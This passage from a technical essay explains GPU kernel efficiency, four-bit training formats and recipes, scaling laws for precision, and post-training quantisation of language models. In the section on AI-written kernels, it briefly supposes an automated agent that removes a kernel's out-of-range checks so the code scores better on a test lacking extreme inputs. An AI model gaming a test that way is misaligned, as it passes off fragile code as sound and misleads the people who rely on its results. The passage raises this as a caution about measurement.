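| Perfect kernels | 77.5 | 1.29× |
| No waiting | 75 | 1.33× |
| Both | 52.5 | 1.90× |

Perfect kernels would speed up this run slightly less than removing the wait would. If failures also took up 5% of the run's time, preventing them all would speed it up by another 5% or so. Engineers can overlap some communication with arithmetic, just as they overlap memory traffic with arithmetic inside a kernel, but this becomes harder as the arithmetic gets faster. The published utilisation figures don't separate these losses, so we can't tell from them how much of Fu's headroom better kernels could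 recover.

Faster attention also speeds up a whole model less than attention benchmarks suggest. Attention requires as much computation as the rest of a large model only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens, so at 8,000 tokens it accounts for about a ninth of the total. If it also takes a ninth of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole model 6% faster, and a 5% gain in attention speed adds only 0.5%. The benefit is much larger for very long texts.

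In inference, the roofline separates speed lost to inefficient code from speed lost to limited memory bandwidth. The kernels that Together AI's agents wrote for Llama 3.2 1B use 0.2% of a B200's peak FLOP/s, but they reach 64% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows. Better software could therefore bring at most about a 1.6-fold gain, not the 400-fold gain that the FLOP/s percentage alone would suggest.

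### Kernels written by AI

Much kernel work consists of trying variants and timing them, which suits AI agents. *AVO* (2026) applies an evolutionary search to attention kernels on Blackwell. AI agents produce many variants of a kernel, and the search tests them and builds on the best. The paper describes version 4 of FlashAttention as already so highly optimised that further gains take deep knowledge of the hardware, a broad search, and repeated debugging and profiling. Agents can greatly reduce the effort of searching and debugging, but they cannot speed up a kernel much when its tensor cores are already busy 96% of the time.

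AI models can speed up code more when experts have tuned it less, or not at all. Anthropic tests its Claude models by having them speed up a piece of training code. The speed-up they achieved on this task rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026.

How much the 52× speedup implies for real training runs depends on the starting code. If all of it came from using the same hardware better, the original code must have run at less than 2% of the speed the hardware allowed. Code that slow is easy to find. In Schardl's table, switching on the compiler's optimisations and using all the processor's cores makes a C program 58 times as fast, and a competent programmer would routinely do both. A training run that already has 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× in this way, however good the agent is. The result is evidence that AI can now do routine optimisation without much help. It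 is weaker evidence that companies' own training code could become 52 times as fast.

Measurements can also mislead. In Schardl's original table, his team's best code took 0.39 seconds and Intel's own library took 0.41, so the hand-written code seemed faster. But each test did only one multiplication, and the first call to the library is slower than later ones. Over many calls, the library averages about 0.30 seconds per multiplication. Version 4's lead over cuDNN similarly depended on which cuDNN release it was compared with.

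An automated search makes such problems worse, because it keeps whatever does well on the test. Stashuk and colleagues' causal kernel calculates its fixed number from the first block of scores, then checks whether later scores have gone out of range. If they have, it redoes the work with the slower method. Without these checks, the kernel would be faster and still give correct answers on ordinary inputs, so an agent that removed them would do better on a test without extreme inputs.

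## Training with fewer bits per number

Using fewer bits per number raises a chip's peak speed, while better kernels bring a program closer to that peak. In his December 2025 reply to Dettmers, Fu listed four-bit training among the gains still to come. NVIDIA has since trained two large language models mostly in four bits, which provides some evidence of how much of the expected doubling in speed developers can get.

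### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, the *exponent* bits store a power of two, and the *mantissa* bits store the digits after the point:

**value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent**

The number 6, for instance, is 1.5 × 2². The leading 1 is not stored, because all but the smallest numbers begin with it. Extra exponent bits widen the range a format covers, and extra mantissa bits put neighbouring numbers closer together. A name such as E4M3 means 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

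| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest number | In NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2006 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2016 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2020 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2022 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2024 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16, which Google developed, has three more exponent bits and three fewer mantissa bits. It covers the same range as FP32 but in much coarser steps.

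### Why half the bits usually doubles the speed

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, counting the leading 1, so the multiplier combines 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of bits. FP16 needs 121 pairs, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and E2M1 4.

Registers and wires, by contrast, take up space in proportion to the bits they carry. The adders that sum the products hardly shrink, because they usually keep the sum in 32 bits. Wires that carry 1,024 bits per tick can deliver 64 numbers of 16 bits or 128 numbers of eight bits, which is roughly where the doubling comes from. A BF16 multiplier combines about half as many bit pairs as an FP16 multiplier, yet NVIDIA's tensor cores run both formats at the same speed.

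Chip designers can make the speedup from using fewer bits larger or smaller than the doubling. On Blackwell GPUs, six-bit arithmetic is no faster than eight-bit, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA. Four-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as eight-bit on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. Four-bit multipliers are so small that designers can add many more of them if they also find room for the wires and adders. NVIDIA probably made some of that room on the GB300 by cutting back 64-bit circuits.

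### From 32 bits to eight

Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the 16-bit circuits NVIDIA added in 2016 replaced software emulation. However, converting every number to FP16 can ruin a training run in three ways.

First, small numbers can be rounded to zero. During training, the computer calculates a *gradient* for each parameter, which is the rate at which the model's error changes with that parameter. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero and the parameter doesn't change. *Loss scaling* prevents this. The program multiplies the error, or *loss*, by a constant such as 8,192 before it calculates the gradients, which makes every gradient 8,192 times as large. The gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store. The program then divides the gradients by 8,192 in FP32 before it updates the parameters.

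Rounding can also erase small parameter updates. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a parameter equals 1 and a training step should raise it by 0.0001, FP16 rounds the result back to 1, and a thousand such steps have no effect. Training programs therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32, apply the updates to that copy, and make a new 16-bit copy for the next step's multiplications.

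Long sums are the remaining problem. Above 2,048, FP16 can store only even numbers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. A program that adds 8,192 ones in FP16 gets stuck at 2,048. Every entry in a large matrix product is a long sum, so tensor cores can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in FP32.

Engineers call this combination *mixed-precision training*. BF16's wide range usually makes loss scaling unnecessary, but training with BF16 still needs the FP32 master copy and the FP32 sums.

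With eight bits, a single scaling constant no longer works, because the E4M3 format covers only sizes from about 0.002 to 448. According to *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), Banner and colleagues showed in 2018 that image networks can train accurately in eight bits, with careful scaling and higher-precision sums. Later methods gave each group of numbers its own scale factor. In NVIDIA's FP8 recipe, each 128-by-128 square of weights has its own factor, and so does each run of 128 gradients or *activations* (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next). The linear layers in the network's first block and last two blocks stay in BF16.

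Doubling peak speed made training less than twice as fast. According to Castro and colleagues, JetFire, a method for training transformers with eight-bit whole numbers, made complete runs about 40% faster.

### A four-bit block by hand

An E2M1 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. The 16 possible bit patterns give only 15 different values because plus and minus zero are equal. The program divides each block of weights by a shared scale factor to fit them onto this list.

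MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one eight-bit scale for each block of 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale in E4M3, so the scale can also fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also has an FP32 scale for the whole matrix, which the following example leaves out.

A short block might contain 0.84, −0.40, 0.20 and 0.06. The largest number should become 6, so the ideal scale is 0.84 / 6 = 0.14. The nearest number in E4M3 is 0.140625, but MXFP4 has to use either 0.125 or 0.25. A scale of 0.125 would turn 0.84 into 6.72, which is above the maximum of 6, so the program rounds the scale up to 0.25.

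| Original | NVFP4: divided by scale | Rounded | Restored | MXFP4: divided by scale | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 5.97 | 6 | 0.844 | 3.36 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −0.40 | −2.84 | −3 | −0.422 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.375 |
| 0.20 | 1.42 | 1.5 | 0.211 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The largest error is 0.09 in MXFP4 and 0.02 in NVFP4. MXFP4 also loses the smallest number completely and leaves the values 4 and 6 unused.

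The scale factors also take up memory. An MXFP4 block needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. An NVFP4 block needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. The eight-bit version of MXFP4 takes 8.25 bits per number, so moving from it to NVFP4 cuts memory use by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

NVFP4's extra quarter of a bit seems worthwhile. NVIDIA trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. Compared with BF16, training loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

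### The case for stopping at eight bits

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave a quantitative reason to expect little from four-bit training. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and fitted their formulas mainly to models with 30 million to 220 million parameters. They found that lower precision has much the same effect as removing parameters. For a model with *N* parameters and *P* bits per number, the effective number of parameters is

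**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

Here γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube comes from rounding three things: the weights, the activations and the numbers used in attention.

Fewer bits also make training cheaper. Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost is proportional to *P*, so a developer who halves the precision can afford twice as many parameters. The best precision is the one that gives the most effective parameters for the money, which means the largest value of (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. Setting the derivative to zero gives

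**e^(P/γ) = 1 + 3P/γ**

and the solution is P ≈ 1.9γ. The budget does not appear in this equation, so the optimum is the same for small and large runs. Their fits put it at 7 to 8 bits, which implies that γ is about 4. The table uses that value.

| Bits | Share of parameters that is effective | Parameters for the same money | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.29 |
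| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.78 |

Going from 16 bits to eight yields 37% more effective parameters, and going on to four loses most of that gain.

Kumar and colleagues also trained models in BF16 and quantised them afterwards. The damage from quantising grew with the number of training tokens per parameter and fell exponentially with the number of bits kept. Their explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so rounding destroys more. Past a certain point, extra training made the quantised model worse. They estimate that this effect starts to matter at around five bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Llama 3's eight-billion-parameter version was trained on about 2,000. Models trained in low precision lost less when quantised, which is an argument for four-bit training.

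The optimum of 7 to 8 bits depends on how Kumar and colleagues rounded the numbers. They used one scale factor for each matrix or each channel (a row or column of the matrix), so a single large value could make many small ones round to zero. They also rounded numbers only in the forward pass, and simulated the low-precision arithmetic on H100s. They present their trends as suggestive, and acknowledge that changes to a model's design can close much of the gap.

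### When four bits beat eight

Four-bit training is better than eight-bit training if the model keeps more than half of the effective parameters it has at eight bits, because halving the bits doubles the number of parameters a developer can train on the same budget. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives 39% when γ = 4. Castro and colleagues found 64% for their own method, Quartet.

Quartet uses MXFP4 for all three matrix multiplications in a linear layer. Castro and colleagues fitted a similar scaling law to small Llama-type models, with an added term for training data. They found that rounding in the forward pass acts like using fewer parameters, while rounding in the backward pass acts like using less data. Training with Quartet was equivalent to training in FP8 with 64% of the parameters and 94% of the data.

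Multiplying these figures by the speed-up gives the gain in effective compute, because computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. If four-bit arithmetic doubles the speed, the gain is 2 × 0.64 × 0.94 = 1.20. On a gaming card with a Blackwell chip, the measured speed-up for training was at most about 1.8-fold, which reduces the gain to 1.08. By this calculation, four-bit training yields 8% to 20% more effective compute than eight-bit training, far less than the doubling in speed listed on a data sheet.

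The gain from four-bit training depends heavily on the method. The strongest earlier method that Castro and colleagues tested kept 50% of the parameters and 15% of the data, so at twice the speed, its effective compute would be only 0.15 times that of FP8 training. Better methods could raise the gain further, at least until they keep all the parameters and data and the gain equals the hardware speed-up.

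### Large models trained in four bits

NVIDIA's recipe for larger models uses four measures to limit the damage:

- Engineers keep the most sensitive layers, most of them at the end of the network, in BF16.
- Before some multiplications, a *Hadamard transform* replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them. The group 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, so the largest number is half as big and easier to store. Transforming both matrices in the same way leaves their product unchanged.
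- *Stochastic rounding* removes a bias from the gradients. The number 2.25 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, while stochastic rounding gives 3 a quarter of the time, so the average is correct.
- Each square of 16 by 16 weights shares a scale factor. The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass reads it along its columns. With ordinary blocks, one weight could round to two different values, and the gradients would belong to a slightly different network.

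In 2025 NVIDIA used this recipe to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and compared it with an FP8 version. The four-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58% and the eight-bit one 62.62%. In coding, they averaged 56.7% and 59.5% respectively, though NVIDIA suspects noise in the test. Leaving out any of the four measures made training worse, and putting every linear layer in FP4 made it diverge, meaning that the loss stopped improving and rose sharply.

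The first production model in the table below to use the recipe came in 2026. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained that model, which has 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 12 billion parameters for each token. The last 15% of the network, the attention projections and the embedding layers (which turn tokens into lists of numbers) stayed in BF16. One step in its Mamba layers used FP8, because too many values became zero in FP4. (A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing all its tokens.)

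NVIDIA found one side effect, which was that 7% of the model's parameters had gradients of exactly zero by the end of training. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens. Many of these gradients would have been tiny in BF16 anyway, so the effect on the finished model may be small.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a still larger run, in which a model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active per token) was trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much low precision raised the loss, NVIDIA made copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The four-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This method could understate the gap, since the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in four bits, and in two of the three tests the gap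 was slightly larger at the end than at the start. Ultra's loss also diverged late in training. Switching to BF16 did not fix this, which suggests that the number format was not the immediate cause.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, with full BF16 runs to a trillion tokens. They combined NVIDIA's recipe with techniques from Quartet's successor and other work, and cut the final loss gap by 0.24 percentage points on an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.36 points on a 30-billion-parameter one.

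| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Extra loss from FP4 | Kept in higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2025 test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5%, against FP8 | 16% of linear layers |
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2%, against BF16 | last 15% of the network |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | under 0.81%, against BF16 | last 15% |
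| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | – | last 15%, attention projections and others |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, against short BF16 continuations | last 15%, attention projections and others |

Agrusa and colleagues also show why short runs are poor guides. Their eight-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) had reported results close to BF16 for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but after only 100 billion tokens.

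The large runs show that four-bit training can work at scale. However, all the models in the table come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and all are hybrids with many Mamba layers and few attention layers. An ordinary transformer has many more attention layers, so keeping its attention projections in BF16 would slow training more.

### What a developer gains from the move to four bits

NVIDIA's 2025 report covers accuracy, not running time, but its layer counts allow a rough estimate of the speed-up. The 12-billion-parameter model has 62 blocks, of which the FP8 recipe leaves three in BF16 and the FP4 recipe leaves ten. A GB200 does FP8 arithmetic twice as fast as BF16, and FP4 four times as fast. If every block involves the same amount of work and the whole network would take one unit of time in BF16, the FP8 version would take (59/62)/2 + 3/62 = 0.52 units and the FP4 version (52/62)/4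 + 10/62 = 0.37. The FP4 version would therefore be about 1.4 times as fast as the FP8 version.

| FP4 speed-up over the FP8 recipe | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive blocks in BF16 | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| Sensitive blocks in FP8 | 1.8× | 2.4× |

The second row is realistic, since NVIDIA recommends either BF16 or its block-scaled FP8 for the sensitive layers. Full training runs would gain less than the table shows, because the table leaves out attention, communication between chips and parameter updates.

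Making up for the higher loss takes more training tokens, which offsets some or all of the speed-up. In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4, closing a loss gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.5% would take about 59% more tokens, which would more than cancel a 1.4-fold speed-up, while a gap of 0.4% would take only about 13% more. The rate comes from a single experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, and closing a gap late in a long run probably takes more tokens because loss falls more slowly then. But developers can also shrink the gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of training, and some may accept a slightly higher loss if benchmark scores hardly change.

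### The two halvings that remain

Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings. Only two remain, from four to two and from two to one, and each will bring a smaller gain than the ones before.

After the sign, a two-bit number has one bit left for the exponent and mantissa, and a one-bit number has none. Nearly all the information about a number's size then has to come from the shared scale, which takes up a larger share of the memory as the numbers shrink. If each block of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale, four-bit numbers take 4.5 bits each, two-bit numbers 2.5 and one-bit numbers 1.5, so going from four bits to one cuts memory by a factor of three instead of four.

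The parts of a model that stay in higher precision also take up a growing share of the running time as the rest gets faster. The next table assumes that 16% of the work remains in BF16 and that chips double the speed of the rest each time the number of bits is halved.

| Bits per number | Bits including scale | Speed-up over BF16 | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
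| 4 | 4.5 | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.8× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.7× | 1.2× |

These figures favour the shorter formats, because two-bit training would probably need to do more than 16% of the work in higher precision. The speed-up would also require new hardware, because Blackwell's tensor cores have no floating-point format below four bits.

Training below four bits is possible. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with one-bit weights and activations, although it rounds numbers only in the forward pass. The best trade-off between accuracy and model size was still at about four bits, slightly ahead of three.

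If chip makers and researchers solved all these problems without any loss of accuracy, one-bit training would be about 1.7 times as fast as four-bit training under the table's assumptions. FP16 speed per dollar has grown by 41% a year over the long run, and at that rate it increases by the same factor in a little over a year and a half.

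## Quantising trained models

A developer can shrink a model already trained in 16 bits by quantising it. The usual method stores only the weights in fewer bits and still does the arithmetic in 16 bits, so any gain in speed comes from reading less data from memory.

The table gives figures for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The last column gives the maximum that one H100's memory bandwidth allows for a single user.

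| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed | Time to read the weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 2 | 42 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 1 | 21 ms | 48 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 10 ms | 96 |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 1 | 5 ms | 191 |

In practice, quantisation saves less memory than the reduction in bits suggests. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), four-bit quantisation shrank the weights of Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4, probably because some layers stayed in 16 bits. The four-bit model was initially slower than the 16-bit one because the kernel that converted its weights back to 16 bits was inefficient.

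### Rounding a finished model

*Post-training quantisation* takes a finished model and rounds its weights with little or no further training. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, give the usual formula:

**q = clip(round(x / s) + z)**

**restored weight = s × (q − z)**

Here *x* is the original weight, *s* is a scale factor and *z* is a whole number that shifts the range. Clipping replaces any result outside the format's range with the nearest value inside it. Four-bit whole numbers run from −8 to 7.

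Suppose a group of weights is 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. With a scale of 0.1 and no shift, they become 1, −2, 3 and 7, and nothing is lost. But if the last weight is an outlier of 7 instead of 0.7, the scale has to rise to 1, and the other three weights all round to zero. Engineers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale, much as block-scaled formats do in training.

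Plain rounding ignores the inputs that each weight multiplies. A small error in a weight changes the layer's output a lot if those inputs are usually large, but hardly at all if they are near zero. Most methods therefore use *calibration*, which means running some sample text through the model, recording the inputs to each layer, and looking for rounded weights that keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones.

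GPTQ, one of the most widely used methods, also compensates for the error from rounding each weight by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. Suppose an output depends on two weights of 0.4, and the format has only whole numbers. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0. If the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, GPTQ can round the first weight to 0, add the missing 0.4 to the second, and round the resulting 0.8 to 1. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.8, while plain rounding gives 0 and GPTQ gives 1. This works less well when the inputs vary independently.

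Two other common methods rescale numbers before rounding. AWQ enlarges the weights that matter most, so that rounding changes them proportionally less, and shrinks their inputs to match. SmoothQuant shrinks outlying activations and enlarges the corresponding weights. For example, it can turn an activation of 60 and a weight of 0.02 into 6 and 0.2, which have the same product but are easier to store in eight bits. The GPU can then do the arithmetic in eight bits too.

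Calibration text can greatly affect a quantised model's performance. Lian and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to three bits. Its average accuracy was 28% when they calibrated it on Wikipedia articles and 65% when they used worked solutions to maths problems. Calibrating on the worked solutions also reduced its average reasoning length to 12,000 tokens, from 30,000 with Wikipedia.

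### Training a model to tolerate rounding

*Quantisation-aware training* rounds the weights during training, so the model learns with the errors it will have once quantised. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The program therefore rounds in the forward pass but ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients, and it applies the updates to a high-precision copy of the weights. Over many steps, the weights reach values that still work after rounding.

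Lian and colleagues tried one such method, DiscQuant, on the same three-bit model. Accuracy rose to 68%, against 73% for the 16-bit original, and the reasoning was only about 12% longer than the original's. This was only three percentage points more accurate than well-calibrated GPTQ, and it required another round of training. Most people use post-training methods mainly to avoid that extra training.

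### The cache of past tokens

The key-value cache takes up memory too, and it grows with every token. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

With a text that long, quantising the weights from 16 bits to four reduces total memory from 182 GB to 77 GB, a factor of 2.4. Two-bit weights would reduce it only to about 60 GB, because the cache would take up most of the space. Keeping the weights at four bits and quantising the cache to four bits as well would bring the total down to about 46 GB. A smaller cache also takes less time to read from memory, and this saving is larger with many users because each has a separate cache.

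The cache is harder to quantise carefully, because the program has to round new entries while the user is waiting. Eight bits seem safe, since *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that accuracy stays close to the 16-bit level with weights, activations and cache all in eight bits. With all three in four bits, accuracy falls and the reasoning gets longer, though the cache may cause only part of that loss because the weights and activations were quantised too.

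### Why four bits became the usual choice

A model with 30 billion parameters at eight bits uses as much memory as one with 60 billion at four. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) tests which performs better, using more than 35,000 experiments on five families of language models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters and 3 to 16 bits per weight. The models were scored on four tests of language and common sense.

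For a fixed amount of memory, accuracy rose steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits to four, then fell at three. The only exception was the largest BLOOM model, which did slightly but not significantly better with three bits. The largest models in two other families performed almost at chance with three bits.

Going from eight bits to four doubles the number of parameters that fit in the same memory, and does little harm if the blocks are small. Going from four to three makes room for only a third more parameters and halves the number of values a weight can take, from 16 to 8. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer stabilised some three-bit models by keeping the 2% of dimensions with the worst outliers in 16 bits, but four bits still worked better. Shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 added 0.24 bits per weight and improved four-bit models almost as much as a fifth bit would.

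The result is a rule for allocating memory, so it doesn't always determine which model to run. A GPU with 48 GB can hold a 66-billion-parameter model at five bits but not a 175-billion-parameter one at four. If those are the only two models available, the smaller one is better at five bits than at four.

Dettmers, who later came to see quantisation research as nearly exhausted, has written that all of the study's findings ended up in NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware. But the main experiments covered only methods without calibration, and a side result suggested that calibration could change the optimal number of bits. With weights quantised in blocks of 64, two-bit GPTQ, which uses calibration, predicted text better than three-bit quantisation without it.

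### Models that start out in four bits

Some developers now release their models in four-bit form. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did the last stage of these two models' training with the experts' weights already in the four-bit format MXFP4. The experts contain more than 90% of the parameters. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and takes up about 65 GB, or 4.5 bits per parameter, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU.

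Google also offers a version of its Gemma 4 12B that had quantisation-aware training. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists the file at 7.0 GB, compared with roughly 24 GB for 12 billion parameters in 16 bits. Anyone who runs these models already has the saving from four-bit weights, and any further saving has to come from using fewer bits.

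### Two bits and ternary weights

In a *ternary* model, every weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale factor shared by a group of weights. The best-known example is BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has two billion parameters and was trained on four trillion tokens with ternary weights from the start. The 1.58 in its name is approximately log₂ 3, the number of bits needed to choose among three equally likely values.

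Actual files are a little larger. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit in one byte, for 1.6 bits per weight. A block of 128 weights doesn't divide evenly by five, so it takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. A 16-bit scale for each block adds 0.125 bits per weight. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) surveys 29 ternary models with up to 235 billion parameters. The ones it describes as trained from scratch have at most eight billion, so none of them is a test of the approach near the size of the leading models.

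Converting a trained model to ternary takes far less data than training a ternary model from scratch. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) converts reasoning models with only four million tokens of calibration text. A converted Qwen3-1.7B reached about 90% of BitNet's average score on four maths and coding tests with a millionth of the tokens, not counting those used to train Qwen3 originally. BitNet is also ternary, so this comparison does not measure how much ability Qwen3 lost in the conversion. Conversion harmed small models more than large ones, and mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones of similar size.

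Similarly, in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), two-bit weights made models repeat themselves and run out of tokens before finishing. The effect was mild for Qwen3-32B and much stronger for Qwen3-8B.

A nominal bit count can also be misleading. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a "two-bit" version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that stores references to a *codebook*, a table of typical weight patterns. Each expert had its own codebook, which raised the true size to 7.23 bits per weight, well above an ordinary four-bit version. Despite its larger size, the model solved only 20 of 40 maths problems, compared with 26 for the four-bit version, though 40 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

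### Where quality suffers

Average scores on short tests can hide losses on other tasks. The table shows results from Lian and colleagues for GPTQ. The first score column gives the average over six reasoning benchmarks, and the last gives the score on a test in which a model calls software tools over several turns.

| Model | Bits | Reasoning score | Extra reasoning tokens | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
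| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5% | – | 52.1% |
| | 4 | 71.6% | 12% | 50.9% |
| | 3 | 67.1% | 49% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8% | – | 55.9% |
| | 4 | 74.6% | 4% | 54.1% |
| | 3 | 74.7% | 19% | 47.3% |

Each reasoning benchmark had at most 100 questions, so a one-point difference means little. But at three bits the larger model lost almost nine points in tool use and nothing on the reasoning tests, so someone who looked only at the reasoning scores would have concluded that quantisation had done no harm.

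The extra tokens also offset some of the speedup. If a quantised model produces each token 1.3 times as fast but needs 28% more of them, it finishes only about 2% sooner. Lian and colleagues timed Qwen3-4B on one set of reasoning problems at 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) had found that quantisation didn't lengthen models' reasoning, and that quantising only the weights to four bits didn't reduce accuracy. It mostly tested models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, which may explain why the newer results differ. At four bits, they don't conflict with it much. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, mild quantisation barely changed the length of reasoning, and the models that lost the most accuracy tended to be those whose reasoning grew most.

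Quantising to four bits hurts performance more on long texts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with up to 72 billion parameters on 9,700 examples, many of which involved finding facts planted in long documents. Eight-bit versions lost less than one percentage point on average. Four-bit versions lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, a calibration-free format from Dettmers's software library. At 128,000 tokens, the average loss for a four-bit method reached 23 points.

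The losses were often larger in languages other than English. In English, accuracy in finding facts fell by at most 4.6 points with any four-bit method. With NF4, it fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 points in less common ones, such as Swahili and Tamil. With AWQ, it fell by 4.7 points in the less common languages.

Quantisation can affect models of similar size very differently. On the multilingual test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Using more bits doesn't always reduce the loss. In *OWL* (2025), which tests recall of passages from novels, the same Llama model lost up to 25 points at eight bits and almost nothing at four. Because these failures are so erratic, they probably come more from how a particular method affects a particular model than from any general limit at four bits, so better methods could fix some of them.

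### Whether heavily trained models are harder to compress

Kumar and colleagues found that models trained on more data degrade more when quantised. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) came to the same conclusion from more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). It projected the trend to 100 trillion tokens and questioned whether low-bit quantisation would still be useful at that scale. But the runs behind this projection used at most 300 billion tokens.

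*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes most of the damage from quantisation to the *learning rate*, which controls the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training to improve the model. In the earlier studies, longer runs also had different learning rates at any given point, so the effects of training length and learning rate were easy to confuse.

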